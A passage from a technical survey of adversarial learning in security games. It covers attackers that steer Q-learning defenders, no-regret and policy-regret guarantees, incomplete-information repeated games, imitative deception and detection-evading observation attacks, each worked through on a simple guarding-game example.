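| 4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Larger | Smaller | 1 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | Smaller | Larger | 2 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.72 | Larger | Smaller | 1 |

The guard visits the smaller target again in rounds 9 and 21, losing 2 each time, and its estimated loss there rises to 1.18. After that it never leaves the larger target, because its estimated loss there approaches 1 but can't exceed it. The attacker hits the smaller target every time. The guard would now lose nothing by guarding the smaller target, but it never tries this and so never corrects the old estimate.

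An attacker who can track a deterministic learner's estimates always knows which target is open. The learner therefore loses at least 1 a round, whatever its learning rule, compared with a game value of 2/3. Over a long run, it does no better than a defender who always guards the larger target.

When the guard explores at random, the attacker can't predict its next choice but can still work out the probabilities. At estimates of 1 and 1.18, the attacker's best choice gains 0.86 in the next round if the exploration temperature is 0.1, 0.82 if it is 0.5 and 0.95 if it is 2. Too little exploration leaves the guard predictable, while too much brings its choice close to a coin flip, which also has a worst-case loss of 1. A temperature of about 0.26 would produce the equilibrium probabilities, but only at these estimates.

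The attacker can also push the defender away from the equilibrium. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the estimates are 0.6 for the larger target and 0.669 for the smaller. The defender then guards the larger target with probability 2/3, so either attack gains 2/3 on average, and an attacker who considers only the current round has no reason to prefer either. But the two attacks change the estimates differently. Hitting the smaller target makes the defender more likely to leave the larger one open, so the attacker's best attack in the next round gains 1.14 on average, compared with 0.90 if it hits the larger target now.

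### Experiments with planning attackers

Arslantas and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of planning in small repeated games. The Q-learners used a step size of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.01, and each result is an average over 100 trials. In a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions per player, the planning attacker earned 0.5340, while an attacker who also used Q-learning earned 0.4465. Against two Q-learners at once, planning cut the attacker's average loss from 0.1470 to 0.0810. Planning did better than Q-learning in both games, but we can't calculate the defender's exploitability from these results because the paper does not report the value of either game.

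To solve the attacker's problem, they divided the range of each estimate into as many as 100 intervals, which becomes impossible in larger games. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) extend the attack to a network whose state changes during play, where the defender keeps 36 estimates. Dividing the range of each into 100 intervals would create $10^{72}$ cells, so they train a neural network to approximate the attacker's value function instead.

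The network has three assets, each of which is either compromised or not. At each step, the attacker can attack at most one asset and the defender can protect at most one. An attack on an unprotected asset succeeds with probability 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how much support the asset gets from the others. Protection lowers this probability to between 0.2 and 0.5. The defender uses independent Q-learning with a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95. The "omniscient" attacker knows the game and the learning rule and sees everyone's actions, but it doesn't know the defender's next random draw.

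Each experiment averages 50 trials of 2,000 episodes, at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. Arslantas and colleagues report that the omniscient attacker consistently earned much more than the defender. This is weak evidence of manipulation, since some attacks succeed even against a protected asset. The omniscient attacker also outperformed an ordinary Q-learning attacker facing the same defender, which is stronger evidence. This advantage shrank as the defender explored more.

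The omniscient attacker's total reward rose with the temperature, however, so more exploration did not make the defender safer overall. The guarding game suggests that this is because a defender who acts nearly at random is hard to steer, but even an attacker who doesn't plan can do well against it. A defender choosing a temperature should therefore consider the total loss as well as the gap between attackers.

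Another baseline attacker has access to the defender's estimates but maximises only its immediate reward. The planning attacker beat this baseline even when it used a value network with no hidden layers, and did better still with three. This shows that planning ahead gives an advantage beyond access to the estimates. The size of that advantage is hard to judge because the reward comparisons appear only as charts.

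The paper also bounds the error from planning over a sample of possible estimates instead of all of them. If every possible state lies within $\Delta$ of a sampled one, the error in a single planning step is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{|D|}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max|r_u|,$$

where $|D|$ is the number of defender actions and $r_u$ is the attacker's reward. After many steps, the total error is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, this is about 12 million times $\Delta/\tau$ times the largest reward. The attacker's whole discounted return can't exceed 20 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if $\Delta/\tau$ is below about two millionths, which is out of reach in a space with 36 estimates. The case for the method rests on the experiments, which give a lower bound on the damage, as with any trained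 attacker.

### Defenders with no regret

Some learning rules, called no-regret algorithms, limit what any steering can achieve. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that no attacker can take more than the game value per round from such a learner in a repeated zero-sum matrix game, apart from an amount that vanishes on average. The guarding game shows why. If the attacker hits the larger target in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, the better of the two fixed guard positions would have lost $\min(1-q,\,2q)$ a round. This is never more than the game value, so

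$$\frac{\text{total loss}}{T} \le \min(1-q,\,2q) + \frac{\text{regret}}{T} \le \frac{2}{3} + \frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

This argument holds for any order of attacks, even if the attacker knows the learning rule perfectly, as long as it can't see the current random draw.

An attacker can still exploit the learner's regret, which can be substantial in a short engagement. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies how much of it a well-informed attacker can take from a common family of no-regret learners. For EXP3, a no-regret algorithm that uses only the losses of its own actions, the standard regret bound is $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$ for $T$ rounds, $k$ actions and losses between 0 and 1. In the guarding game, where losses go up to 2, the bound is about $6.2\sqrt{T}$. It guarantees an average loss below 1 only after about 350 rounds, and an average loss within 0.05 of the game value only after about 15,500.

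Q-learning with a constant step size has no such guarantee. The deterministic guard above ends up losing 1 a round when guarding the smaller target would have lost nothing, so its regret grows by 1 every round. Exploration at a fixed temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the updates to the guard's estimates don't shrink over time and its probabilities keep drifting away from the equilibrium. The attacker gains more than 2/3 whenever they differ from the equilibrium, so the average loss stays above the game value.

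The ceiling can fail if the game isn't zero-sum. Deng and colleagues give an example with these payoffs, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number:

| Attacker's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Attacker 0, learner $\epsilon$ | Attacker −2, learner −1 | Attacker −2, learner 0 |
| Bottom | Attacker 0, learner −1 | Attacker −2, learner 1 | Attacker 2, learner 0 |

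An attacker who openly commits to fixed probabilities can earn at most 0 a round here, which is the Stackelberg value with the attacker moving first. The attacker can do better against a "mean-based" learner, which nearly always plays the action with the best total so far. Many common no-regret algorithms, including EXP3, are mean-based. The attacker plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The attacker then switches to Bottom. Left's total soon drops below zero, and Mid's is still far below zero from the first half, so the learner plays Right for nearly all of the second half. The attacker earns 2 a round in that half, or an average of 1 over the whole game.

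The learner can prevent this by keeping its swap regret low as well. Swap regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by always replacing one action with another. In the example, playing Mid whenever it played Right would have earned the learner 1 per round in the second half. Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can't beat the Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The same holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions, like the guard. This matters for deployed security games like those at Los Angeles airport, which weren't zero-sum.

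The attacker's planning problem against a mean-based learner has one state variable for each of the learner's actions, which is the action's total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies that question. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that even the Stackelberg strategy can take a lot of computation to find. This difficulty gives the defender some practical protection but no guarantee.

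### Policy regret

Regret compares the defender's losses with those of another action while holding the attacker's moves fixed. An attacker who reacts would have moved differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which includes the reaction. If $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$, and the defender plays $X_1,\dots,X_T$, its policy regret is

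$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Ordinary regret uses $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, as if the defender could secretly switch to $y$ in one round without changing any earlier round.

The difference is greatest when an action has lasting effects. Suppose one opening move lets the attacker inflict a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the defender does, while any other opening leads to no loss. A defender that makes the bad move has zero ordinary regret, because no later action would have helped, but its policy regret grows by 1 each round. No learner can rule out such moves in advance, and Arora and colleagues (2012) prove that an attacker with unlimited memory can force policy regret to grow in proportion to $T$.

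In their second example, the attacker runs its own copy of EXP3, the defender's learning rule, and sets each action's loss to the probability that the copy gives that action. This pushes the defender towards choosing evenly, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. A defender who always chose the same action would soon lose almost nothing, because the attacker's copy would learn to avoid that action.

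If the attacker remembers only the last few rounds, the defender can hold each action for a batch of rounds and then update once on the batch's average loss. For EXP3, this limits policy regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$. At that rate, reducing the average regret per round to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

Low policy regret can be a poor goal for security. Suppose the attacker in the guarding game hits whichever target was open in the previous round. Always guarding the larger target then loses 1 a round, and always guarding the smaller one loses 2. A defender who holds its position for long batches loses at least 1 in every round of a batch after the first, yet its policy regret is low because neither fixed position does better. An ordinary no-regret defender would keep its average loss close to 2/3 or less. Policy regret is useful here only if the comparison includes randomised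 policies.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low ordinary regret and low policy regret can even be incompatible. In its example, repeating an action earns 1/2 a round, switching after two identical actions earns 1 for that round, and any round that follows two different actions earns nothing. Always repeating gives the best total, but its ordinary regret is 1/2 a round, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the player could have switched without the opponent reacting, earning 1 each time. The conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only gradually to recent moves, but an attacker who plans over the defender's estimates has no reason to do so.

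*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to games with changing states and compares the learner with the best fixed policy instead of the best fixed action. If the attacker best-responds to each new policy, low policy regret means the learner's average result approaches the game value. The paper's algorithms achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the attacker has limited memory, follows a fixed response rule, and responds similarly to similar policies. Without the first two conditions, efficient learning is impossible in general. The guarantee from the guarding game therefore doesn't automatically apply to a plant in which one bad action can cause lasting damage.

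### Opponent shaping and tampering with stored data

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on an opponent's learning, and it doesn't always require a copy of the opponent's estimates. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) simulates players who fix their strategy before facing a reinforcement learner. One strategy kept the two players' average payoffs almost equal, while a tougher one won by a wide margin. In another case, the player with the fixed strategy stayed ahead for a long time before both settled on cooperation. Keeping the learning rule secret may therefore not be enough to prevent steering.

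An attacker can also corrupt the data a controller learns from, without touching the plant. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Chekan and Langbort, 2020) considers a controller that learns the matrices $A$ and $B$ of a linear plant while running it. The controller's cost is quadratic in the state and the control signal. The controller always receives the correct current state, but the attacker alters older states in the database used for learning. Bad estimates of $A$ and $B$ lead to bad control signals, although the correct current readings might help the controller recover.

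Regret here is the extra cost relative to a controller that knows $A$ and $B$. Without an attack, the learning algorithm keeps regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. In simulations of 8,000 steps, repeated 50 times, regret under attack appeared to grow linearly. The proposed remedy widens the range of plants the controller allows for, using a known limit on the error in each stored value. The modified controller kept its estimates close to the true values and had lower regret than the original.

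The theoretical guarantee is less clear. Chekan and Langbort describe the corrected regret as linear in one place and sublinear in another. If the attacker can alter every stored state by a fixed amount, their bound contains a term that grows as $T^{3/2}$, which is faster than either description allows. The simulated plant is also very easy to control, because only a thousandth of its state carries over from one step to the next, so it returns almost to zero without any control. A plant that amplifies its own errors would be a much harder test.

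## Attackers that hide or selectively reveal what they know

An attacker that can't tamper with the defender's data can still influence what the defender learns, because the attacker's actions are part of that data. Kouam and Rass compared intruders that differed in what they knew about the defence. An attacker may also know something about the game itself, such as which target is valuable, and must then decide how much of that knowledge to use.

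### Why using private information reveals it

*Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) illustrates the problem with a small example. There are two equally likely states, and only the attacker learns which one is real. In each round, the attacker chooses Top or Bottom and the defender chooses Left or Right. The attacker gains 1 from Top and Left in state one, 1 from Bottom and Right in state two, and nothing otherwise. Both sides see each other's actions, but the defender doesn't see the payoffs, which would quickly reveal the state.

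If there is only one round, the attacker should play Top in state one and Bottom in state two. The defender can only guess, so the attacker gains 1/2 on average. In a long game, this policy works only once. After seeing Top, the defender knows that the state is one and plays Right from then on, so the attacker's average gain falls towards 0.

The attacker can instead ignore what it knows and flip a coin in every round. The defender then learns nothing, and the attacker gains 1/4 per round whatever the defender does.

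An attacker that uses its knowledge only part of the time soon does worse than one that chooses its actions by flipping a coin. Suppose the attacker plays the action that suits the true state 60% of the time, and the defender knows this percentage but not the state. The attacker gains 0.30 in the first round, 0.24 in each of the next two and 0.21 in the fourth. Its total after four rounds is 0.99, compared with 1.00 for the coin-flipping attacker. By round 21, the defender has enough evidence to hold the attacker's gain per round to about 0.11.

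### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the general solution in the 1960s in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). The reports later became a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann and Maschler, 1995). Renault (2018) surveys the theory under the same title.

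In the general model, chance draws state $k$ with probability $p^k$ and only the attacker learns the result. The state then stays fixed while the two sides repeatedly play a game with payoffs $G^k$ to the attacker. If the attacker ignores the state, both sides are in effect playing the average of the possible games. The value of that average game is the non-revealing value,

$$u(p) = \max_x \min_y \sum_k p^k\, G^k(x,y),$$

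where $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' action probabilities. In the example above, with $p$ as the probability of state one, $u(p) = p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when the states are equally likely.

The attacker may do better by giving away part of its secret at the start. Suppose it wants the defender to see signal $s$ with probability $\lambda_s$ and to hold belief $p_s$ afterwards. It can arrange this whenever the new beliefs average out to the original one, so that $\sum_s \lambda_s p_s = p$. In state $k$ it sends signal $s$ with probability

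$$\frac{\lambda_s\, p_s^k}{p^k},$$

and Bayes' rule then gives the defender exactly the intended belief. The signal can simply be the attacker's first few actions. This is called splitting the belief. If the attacker reveals nothing more after the split, it gains $u(p_s)$ a round at each new belief. The best average it can get this way is

$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max\left\{\sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \;:\; \sum_s \lambda_s p_s = p\right\}.$$

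On a graph, this is the lowest concave curve that never falls below $u$, known as the concave envelope. Aumann and Maschler proved that the attacker can't do better in the long run, so $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$ is the value of the infinitely repeated game. For a game of $T$ rounds, the value per round $v_T$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) \;\le\; v_T(p) \;\le\; \operatorname{cav} u(p) + \frac{M}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_k \sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)},$$

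where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute size.

The upper bound comes from an exact link between using information and revealing it. Let $\sigma^k_{t+1}$ be the attacker's action probabilities in the true state $k$, and let $\bar\sigma_{t+1}$ be the probabilities that the defender expects, averaged over the states. Renault shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p_{t+1}-p_t\| = \mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma^k_{t+1}-\bar\sigma_{t+1}\|,$$

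where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. With the 60% attacker, both sides of this equation equal 0.2 in the first round. Beliefs can't keep moving by that much, because they stay between 0 and 1 and show no trend on average. With two equally likely states, the average movement per round is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.1 over 100 rounds. For most of a long game, the attacker therefore behaves almost as if it were ignoring the state.

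Reversing the signs in the example makes full revelation the best policy. The attacker loses 1 when it plays Top and the defender plays Left in state one, or when it plays Bottom and the defender plays Right in state two. If it ignores the state, it loses an average of 1/4 a round. It avoids every loss by always playing Bottom in state one and Top in state two. This reveals the state immediately, but the defender cannot use that knowledge to make the attacker lose. Here $u(p) = -p(1-p)$, which is 0 when the defender is certain of the state and negative otherwise, so its concave envelope is 0 everywhere.

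Partial revelation can beat both extremes. In another of Gilpin and Sandholm's examples, the defender has three actions and the two states are again equally likely:

| Attacker's action | State one: Left, Middle, Right | State two: Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

An attacker who ignores the state gains 0 on average, because the defender can always play Right. An attacker who reveals the state also gains 0, because the defender plays Middle in state one and Left in state two. The attacker does better by picking one action at the start and repeating it throughout, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state one and 1/4 in state two. After seeing Top, the defender thinks state one has probability 3/4, and its three actions give it average losses of 3, 1 and 1. The attacker therefore gains 1 a round, and the same is true after Bottom.

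In a short game, the attacker has less reason to protect its secret. Renault gives a formula for adding one round to a game of $T$ rounds:

$$v_{T+1}(p) = \frac{1}{T+1}\max_x\min_y\left[G(p,x,y) + T\sum_i \bar{x}(i)\, v_T(p_i)\right].$$

Here $x$ gives the attacker's action probabilities in each state, $G(p,x,y)$ is its expected gain in the first round, $\bar x(i)$ is the overall probability of action $i$, and $p_i$ is the defender's belief after seeing that action. In the original example, the two-round game has a value of 3/8 per round. The attacker flips a coin in the first round, gaining 1/4, and uses its information in the last, gaining 1/2. A long period without suspicious behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has no private information, especially if the engagement is about to end.

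The defender can update its belief correctly only if it knows the attacker's policy, which it rarely does. Renault describes an optimal defence that doesn't require this. The defender tracks the average loss it would have suffered in each state and tries to keep both averages below a target, which is 1/4 in the original example. If only the state-one average is too high, it plays Right, which incurs no loss in state one. If both are too high, by amounts $w_1$ and $w_2$, it plays Left with probability $w_2/(w_1+w_2)$. Its expected loss is then at most $1/4 + 2/\sqrt{T}$ a round, whatever the attacker does. The defence is slow, since this bound takes 1,600 rounds to come within 0.05 of the target, but the attacker can't defeat it by misleading the defender about the attacker's policy.

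Several results relax the assumptions. In *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011), the defender sees only signals of what the attacker does. The value is still a concave envelope, but the attacker now hides the state by keeping the signals independent of it, so it can use its information freely wherever doing so doesn't change the signals. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) gives a very similar result for a secret that changes as a Markov chain. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the concave envelope is still what the attacker can guarantee for a broader class of long-run payoffs than averages.

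If both sides have private information, the infinitely repeated game may have no value. In an example that Renault takes from Mertens and Zamir, the most one player can guarantee is a payoff of −1/4, while the other can only keep that player's payoff from exceeding 0.

### Private information in a plant that changes

In a repeated game, today's actions don't affect tomorrow's options, but in a plant they do. One-sided partially observable stochastic games, which Horák, Bošanský and co-authors formalised, cover this case. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, describe each step as follows:

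1. The attacker sees the state of the plant, and the defender doesn't.
2. Both sides choose an action at the same time.
3. The plant moves to a new state and produces an observation, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions.
4. The defender sees only its own action and the observation, while the attacker sees everything.

The attacker sees everything the defender sees, so it can work out the defender's belief. The analysis therefore needs only that one belief and avoids the nested beliefs that arise when both sides have secrets. The solver tightens a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game until they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the starting belief. Neither side can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by abandoning the strategy the solver returns.

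Kaplowitz and colleagues use this model to study attacks that falsify a controller's observations when both sides can remember the past. They split each step in two and give the waiting player a dummy action, because the attacker acts before the controller. They also answer a question left open by Zhang and colleagues, finding that adding memory doesn't solve the problem in the earlier three-state example, where no policy based on the current reading alone was best from every starting state.

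Giving both the attacker and the controller memory can help either side. In a small game with two decisions, it lowers the controller's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker can adjust its false report to the controller's earlier action. In the video game Freeway, it helps the controller, whose value under attack is 0.817 if both sides have memory and approximately 0.759 if neither does, compared with 0.857 without an attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues say that memory helps the controller detect manipulation.

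In the standard version of Freeway, one fixed sequence of moves was optimal, so a controller could ignore its observations and be immune to the attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the game from one of two similar screens, chosen at random, and let the attacker try to make the controller confuse the two. The test covers only 12 decisions. On randomly generated games, the solver took 52 seconds on a game with about 197,000 states and 2,200 seconds on one with 3.1 million, and every two extra steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30. The method can check small models of a controller's task but can't yet handle a long task in full.

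Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning applies the same approach to an attacker who hides its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually on the assumption that nobody is trying to disguise the reward. The non-cooperative version is a zero-sum Markov game in which both sides see the state but only the attacker knows the reward. The defender must act on its best guess of the reward while still inferring it. The solution uses a recursion like Renault's, with the plant's state added to the defender's belief.

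The guarding game with hidden values is the simplest case. Suppose only the attacker knows which target is worth 2, and the defender finds out about the damage only after the game ends. If $p$ is the probability that the first target is the valuable one, the two targets are worth $1+p$ and $2-p$ on average, and

$$u(p) = \frac{(1+p)(2-p)}{3}.$$

This curve is already concave, so the attacker should reveal nothing. At even odds it picks a target by coin flip and causes a loss of 3/4 a round, compared with 2/3 if the defender knew the values and 1 if there were only one round. A defender who assumes that attackers prefer the valuable target would infer the values poorly, since the equilibrium attacker usually hits the other one when both sides know them. Measuring damage immediately lowers the long-run loss to 2/3, because the first hit on an unguarded target then reveals the values to the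 defender.

### Faster solutions for linear plants

Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, study plants with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which only one player knows the true cost function. They divide the informed player's problem into an outer problem of choosing how much information to reveal at each step and an inner problem of choosing the control signals.

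The method relies on an earlier result that a player with $I$ possible cost functions never needs to randomise among more than $I$ actions at a time. With two cost functions and 10 steps, all possible plays form a tree with 1,024 endings. For any given plan of what to reveal, the method

1. works forward through the tree, using Bayes' rule to find the opponent's belief at each point;
2. averages the cost functions according to those beliefs;
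3. works backwards with a Riccati recursion, a standard calculation for linear-quadratic control, to find the best control signals and the total cost;
4. adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats.

In one test with a known solution, the informed player heads for one of two targets, and its opponent tries to end up close to the same target. The informed player should move in a way that is consistent with either target until a critical time, then reveal its choice completely. The method correctly found this time, about halfway through the game, in less than a minute, compared with five minutes for an earlier method.

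In the other test, the defender has the secret. It is a drone trying to land at one of two sites while an attacker interferes. Random disturbances affect the attacker's velocity, and the drone recalculates its plan at every step. Across 1,600 runs, recalculating lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). Each recalculation took 72 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60, so some probably took longer than the 100-millisecond step.

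The method finds a strategy only for the informed player. A defender could use it to generate a strong attacker that hides what it knows for testing, but would need another method to compute its own best policy.

### Concealing how the attacker represents its surroundings

An attacker may also hide a limitation. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025) consider an attacker that simplifies its map by dividing it into regions. It must use the same action probabilities everywhere in a region, so it moves clumsily where the regions are large. A defender who knows where the large regions are can place an obstacle there.

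In the simulation, the attacker crosses a grid towards a goal, losing 0.1 for each step and gaining 1 on arrival. A type-1 attacker has a detailed map near the start and a coarse one near the goal, while a type-2 attacker has the reverse. The defender assigns equal probability to both types. It watches six steps and then puts up one of two barriers. The attacker sees the barrier and continues.

Guan and colleagues compute the best policy for an attacker who commits to it in advance, with a defender who knows the policy but not the type. Type 2 always goes up at a certain point. Type 1 copies it with probability 0.358 and otherwise goes right, which gives its type away. When the defender sees the attacker go up, it therefore thinks type 1 has probability

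$$\frac{0.5\times 0.358}{0.5\times 0.358+0.5} = 0.264.$$

The attacker's expected reward from this point on depends on its type and the barrier:

| Attacker | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −0.800 | 0.093 |
| Type 2 | 0.095 | −0.225 |

At a belief of 0.264, both barriers give the attacker −0.141 on average, so the defender has no reason to prefer one. Over the whole game, the attacker averages −0.841, compared with −0.978 when the defender knows the attacker's type. Guan and colleagues describe this as a 14% improvement, or 30.5% if the first six steps are not counted.

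The attacker splits the defender's belief, as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem. It turns a belief of 0.5 that the attacker is type 1 into either 0.264 or 1. When the defender starts 80% sure of type 1, type 1 copies type 2 only 9% of the time, which produces almost the same lower belief, 0.26. When the defender starts at 20%, the belief is already below 0.264, and both types take the same path.

A defender who is indifferent between two actions still has to choose its probabilities carefully if the attacker can adapt. Guan and colleagues have the indifferent defender choose each barrier half the time, but an attacker could exploit this by always going up when it is type 1, which would raise its average payoff from −0.841 to about −0.739. Choosing barrier 1 about 85% of the time removes this incentive.

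This is one simulated example, in which the defender knows both possible maps and the attacker's policy. A learned defender would have to estimate these from past attacks, and the attacker could try to distort those estimates too.

### Imitating another type of attacker

When a security game isn't zero-sum, the defender benefits from learning what the attacker wants. An attacker can exploit this by consistently behaving as if it wanted something else, a tactic called imitative deception. Gan and colleagues have studied it, as have Nguyen and Xu.

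Suppose the defender in the guarding game still loses 2 from a hit on the larger target when it is unguarded and 1 from a hit on the smaller, but the attacker values the larger target at 1 and the smaller at 2. A defender who knows this guards the larger target with probability just over 1/3. The attacker then prefers the smaller target, so the defender loses only about 1/3 a round, half its loss in the zero-sum game, and the attacker gains about 2/3.

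If the defender learns the attacker's values by trying different policies and watching the responses, the attacker can pretend to value the targets at 2 and 1. The defender then guards the larger target with probability 2/3, and the attacker hits the smaller one, gaining 4/3 a round while the defender loses 2/3. The attacker gives up some gains to keep up the pretense during learning. For example, when the defender flips a coin to choose which target to guard, the attacker has to hit the larger one and gives up 1/2 a round. It recovers this loss if the defender uses the learned policy for at least three-quarters as long as the learning took.

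The defender can't detect this deception from the attacker's choices, no matter how many it observes, because an attacker who really valued the targets at 2 and 1 could make the same ones. Only outside evidence about what the attacker wants, such as what it does with stolen data, could expose the deception. The damage is limited, however, because the defender ends up with the policy it would have used if it had known nothing about the attacker.

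Dropping the pretence can do more damage but is easy to detect. An attacker who values two targets at 2 and 1 might pretend to value them at 1 and 2, so that the defender guards the first target with probability only 0.35. The attacker then hits the first target, causing an expected loss of 1.3. An attacker with the pretended values would never do this, so a single hit contradicts the values the defender learned. If the defender then returns to guarding the first target with probability 2/3, the loss is limited to about one round.

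### Illusory attacks

An attacker that falsifies observations can also try to make them look normal. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe the illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues as observation attacks with information-theoretic limits on how detectable they can be. In the extreme case, the sequence of observations has the same probability distribution as it would without an attack, so no statistical test on those observations can detect the attack better than chance.

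In the guarding game with a camera, suppose the camera normally indicates each target half the time, the controller always follows it, and the defender learns where the hits landed only much later. The most damaging attack is to always hit the larger target while making the camera indicate the smaller one, but a camera that indicates the same target every time looks suspicious. The attacker can avoid this pattern by hitting each target half the time and always making the camera indicate the other one.

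Between these extremes, the attacker can trade damage for time. If the camera names the smaller target with probability $q$, each report adds on average

$$d = q\ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}$$

to the evidence of an attack. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The sequential test that Rangi and colleagues used against hijackers takes about $\ln(1000)/d$ rounds to detect the attack if the defender requires odds of 1,000 to 1:

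| How often the camera names the smaller target | Loss per round | Rounds until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 343 |
| 50% | 1.5 | Never |

Perfect concealment reduces the attacker's damage per round by a quarter, which is a small loss in a long engagement. Such concealment is harder in a plant, because the false observations must also respond correctly to the controller's actions. The covert attack on a linear plant achieves this if the attacker's model of the plant is exact.

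To detect a perfect illusion, the defender needs information that the attacker can't alter, such as a second sensor or a prompt report of where each hit landed. In the camera example, one such report is enough to show that the camera was wrong. Even without detecting the illusion, the defender can hold the loss to 2/3 per round by ignoring the camera and returning to the equilibrium policy.

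## Attackers that reason about the defender's reasoning

An attacker that hides what it knows has to predict what the defender will conclude from its actions. A recursively reasoning attacker also considers how the defender reasons, and the defender can do the same. This recursion has no natural end, so a usable model has to stop it at some level and assume something about the player at that level.

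### Level-k reasoning and why it cycles

Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, define level-k reasoning recursively. A level-k player acts as though its opponents reason at level k−1, and as though those opponents expect level k−2, down to a level-0 player whose policy the analyst fixes in advance. If $\pi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the level-k policies of the defender and the attacker, and $L$ is the defender's expected loss, then

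$$\pi_k \in \arg\min_{\pi} L(\pi,\sigma_{k-1}), \qquad \sigma_k \in \arg\max_{\sigma} L(\pi_{k-1},\sigma).$$

One player imagines the whole chain of reasoning. A level-2 attacker assumes a level-1 defender, but the real defender may reason quite differently. Lee and colleagues use the model to predict human behaviour and don't claim that people think this way. They cite experiments that put most people between levels 1 and 2.

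In the guarding game, suppose that level-0 players on both sides flip a coin. The higher levels then follow by working out one best response after another:

| Level | Defender guards | Attacker hits | Defender's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coin flip | Coin flip | 1 |
| 1 | Larger | Larger | 1 |
| 2 | Larger | Smaller | 1 |
| 3 | Smaller | Smaller | 2 |
| 4 | Smaller | Larger | 2 |
| 5 | Larger | Larger | 1 |

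As in the earlier example, each side keeps switching targets in response to the other. The pattern repeats every four levels, so level 5 matches level 1. The defender does not guard the larger target with probability 2/3 at any level, and even the average over a full cycle is only 1/2.

Deeper reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a defender more secure. The level-3 defender loses nothing to the level-2 attacker it expects, but its worst-case loss is twice that of a defender who flips a coin. It loses 2 a round to attackers who reason either less deeply than it expects, at level 1, or more deeply, at level 4.

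The results also depend heavily on the level-0 policy. If the level-1 attacker believes that a level-0 defender guards the larger target with probability 0.6, it hits the larger target, and the level-2 defender guards that target. If it believes the probability is 0.7, it hits the smaller target, the level-2 defender guards that one instead, and the defender's worst-case loss rises from 1 to 2. The real attacker is the same in both cases, and further reasoning can't correct a wrong assumption at level 0.

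### Responding to several levels at once

The economists Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant in 2004 called the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If a fraction $f(j)$ of players reason at level $j$, a level-k player believes that its opponent is at level $j$ with probability

$$g_k(j) = \frac{f(j)}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)}, \qquad j < k,$$

and responds to that mixture.

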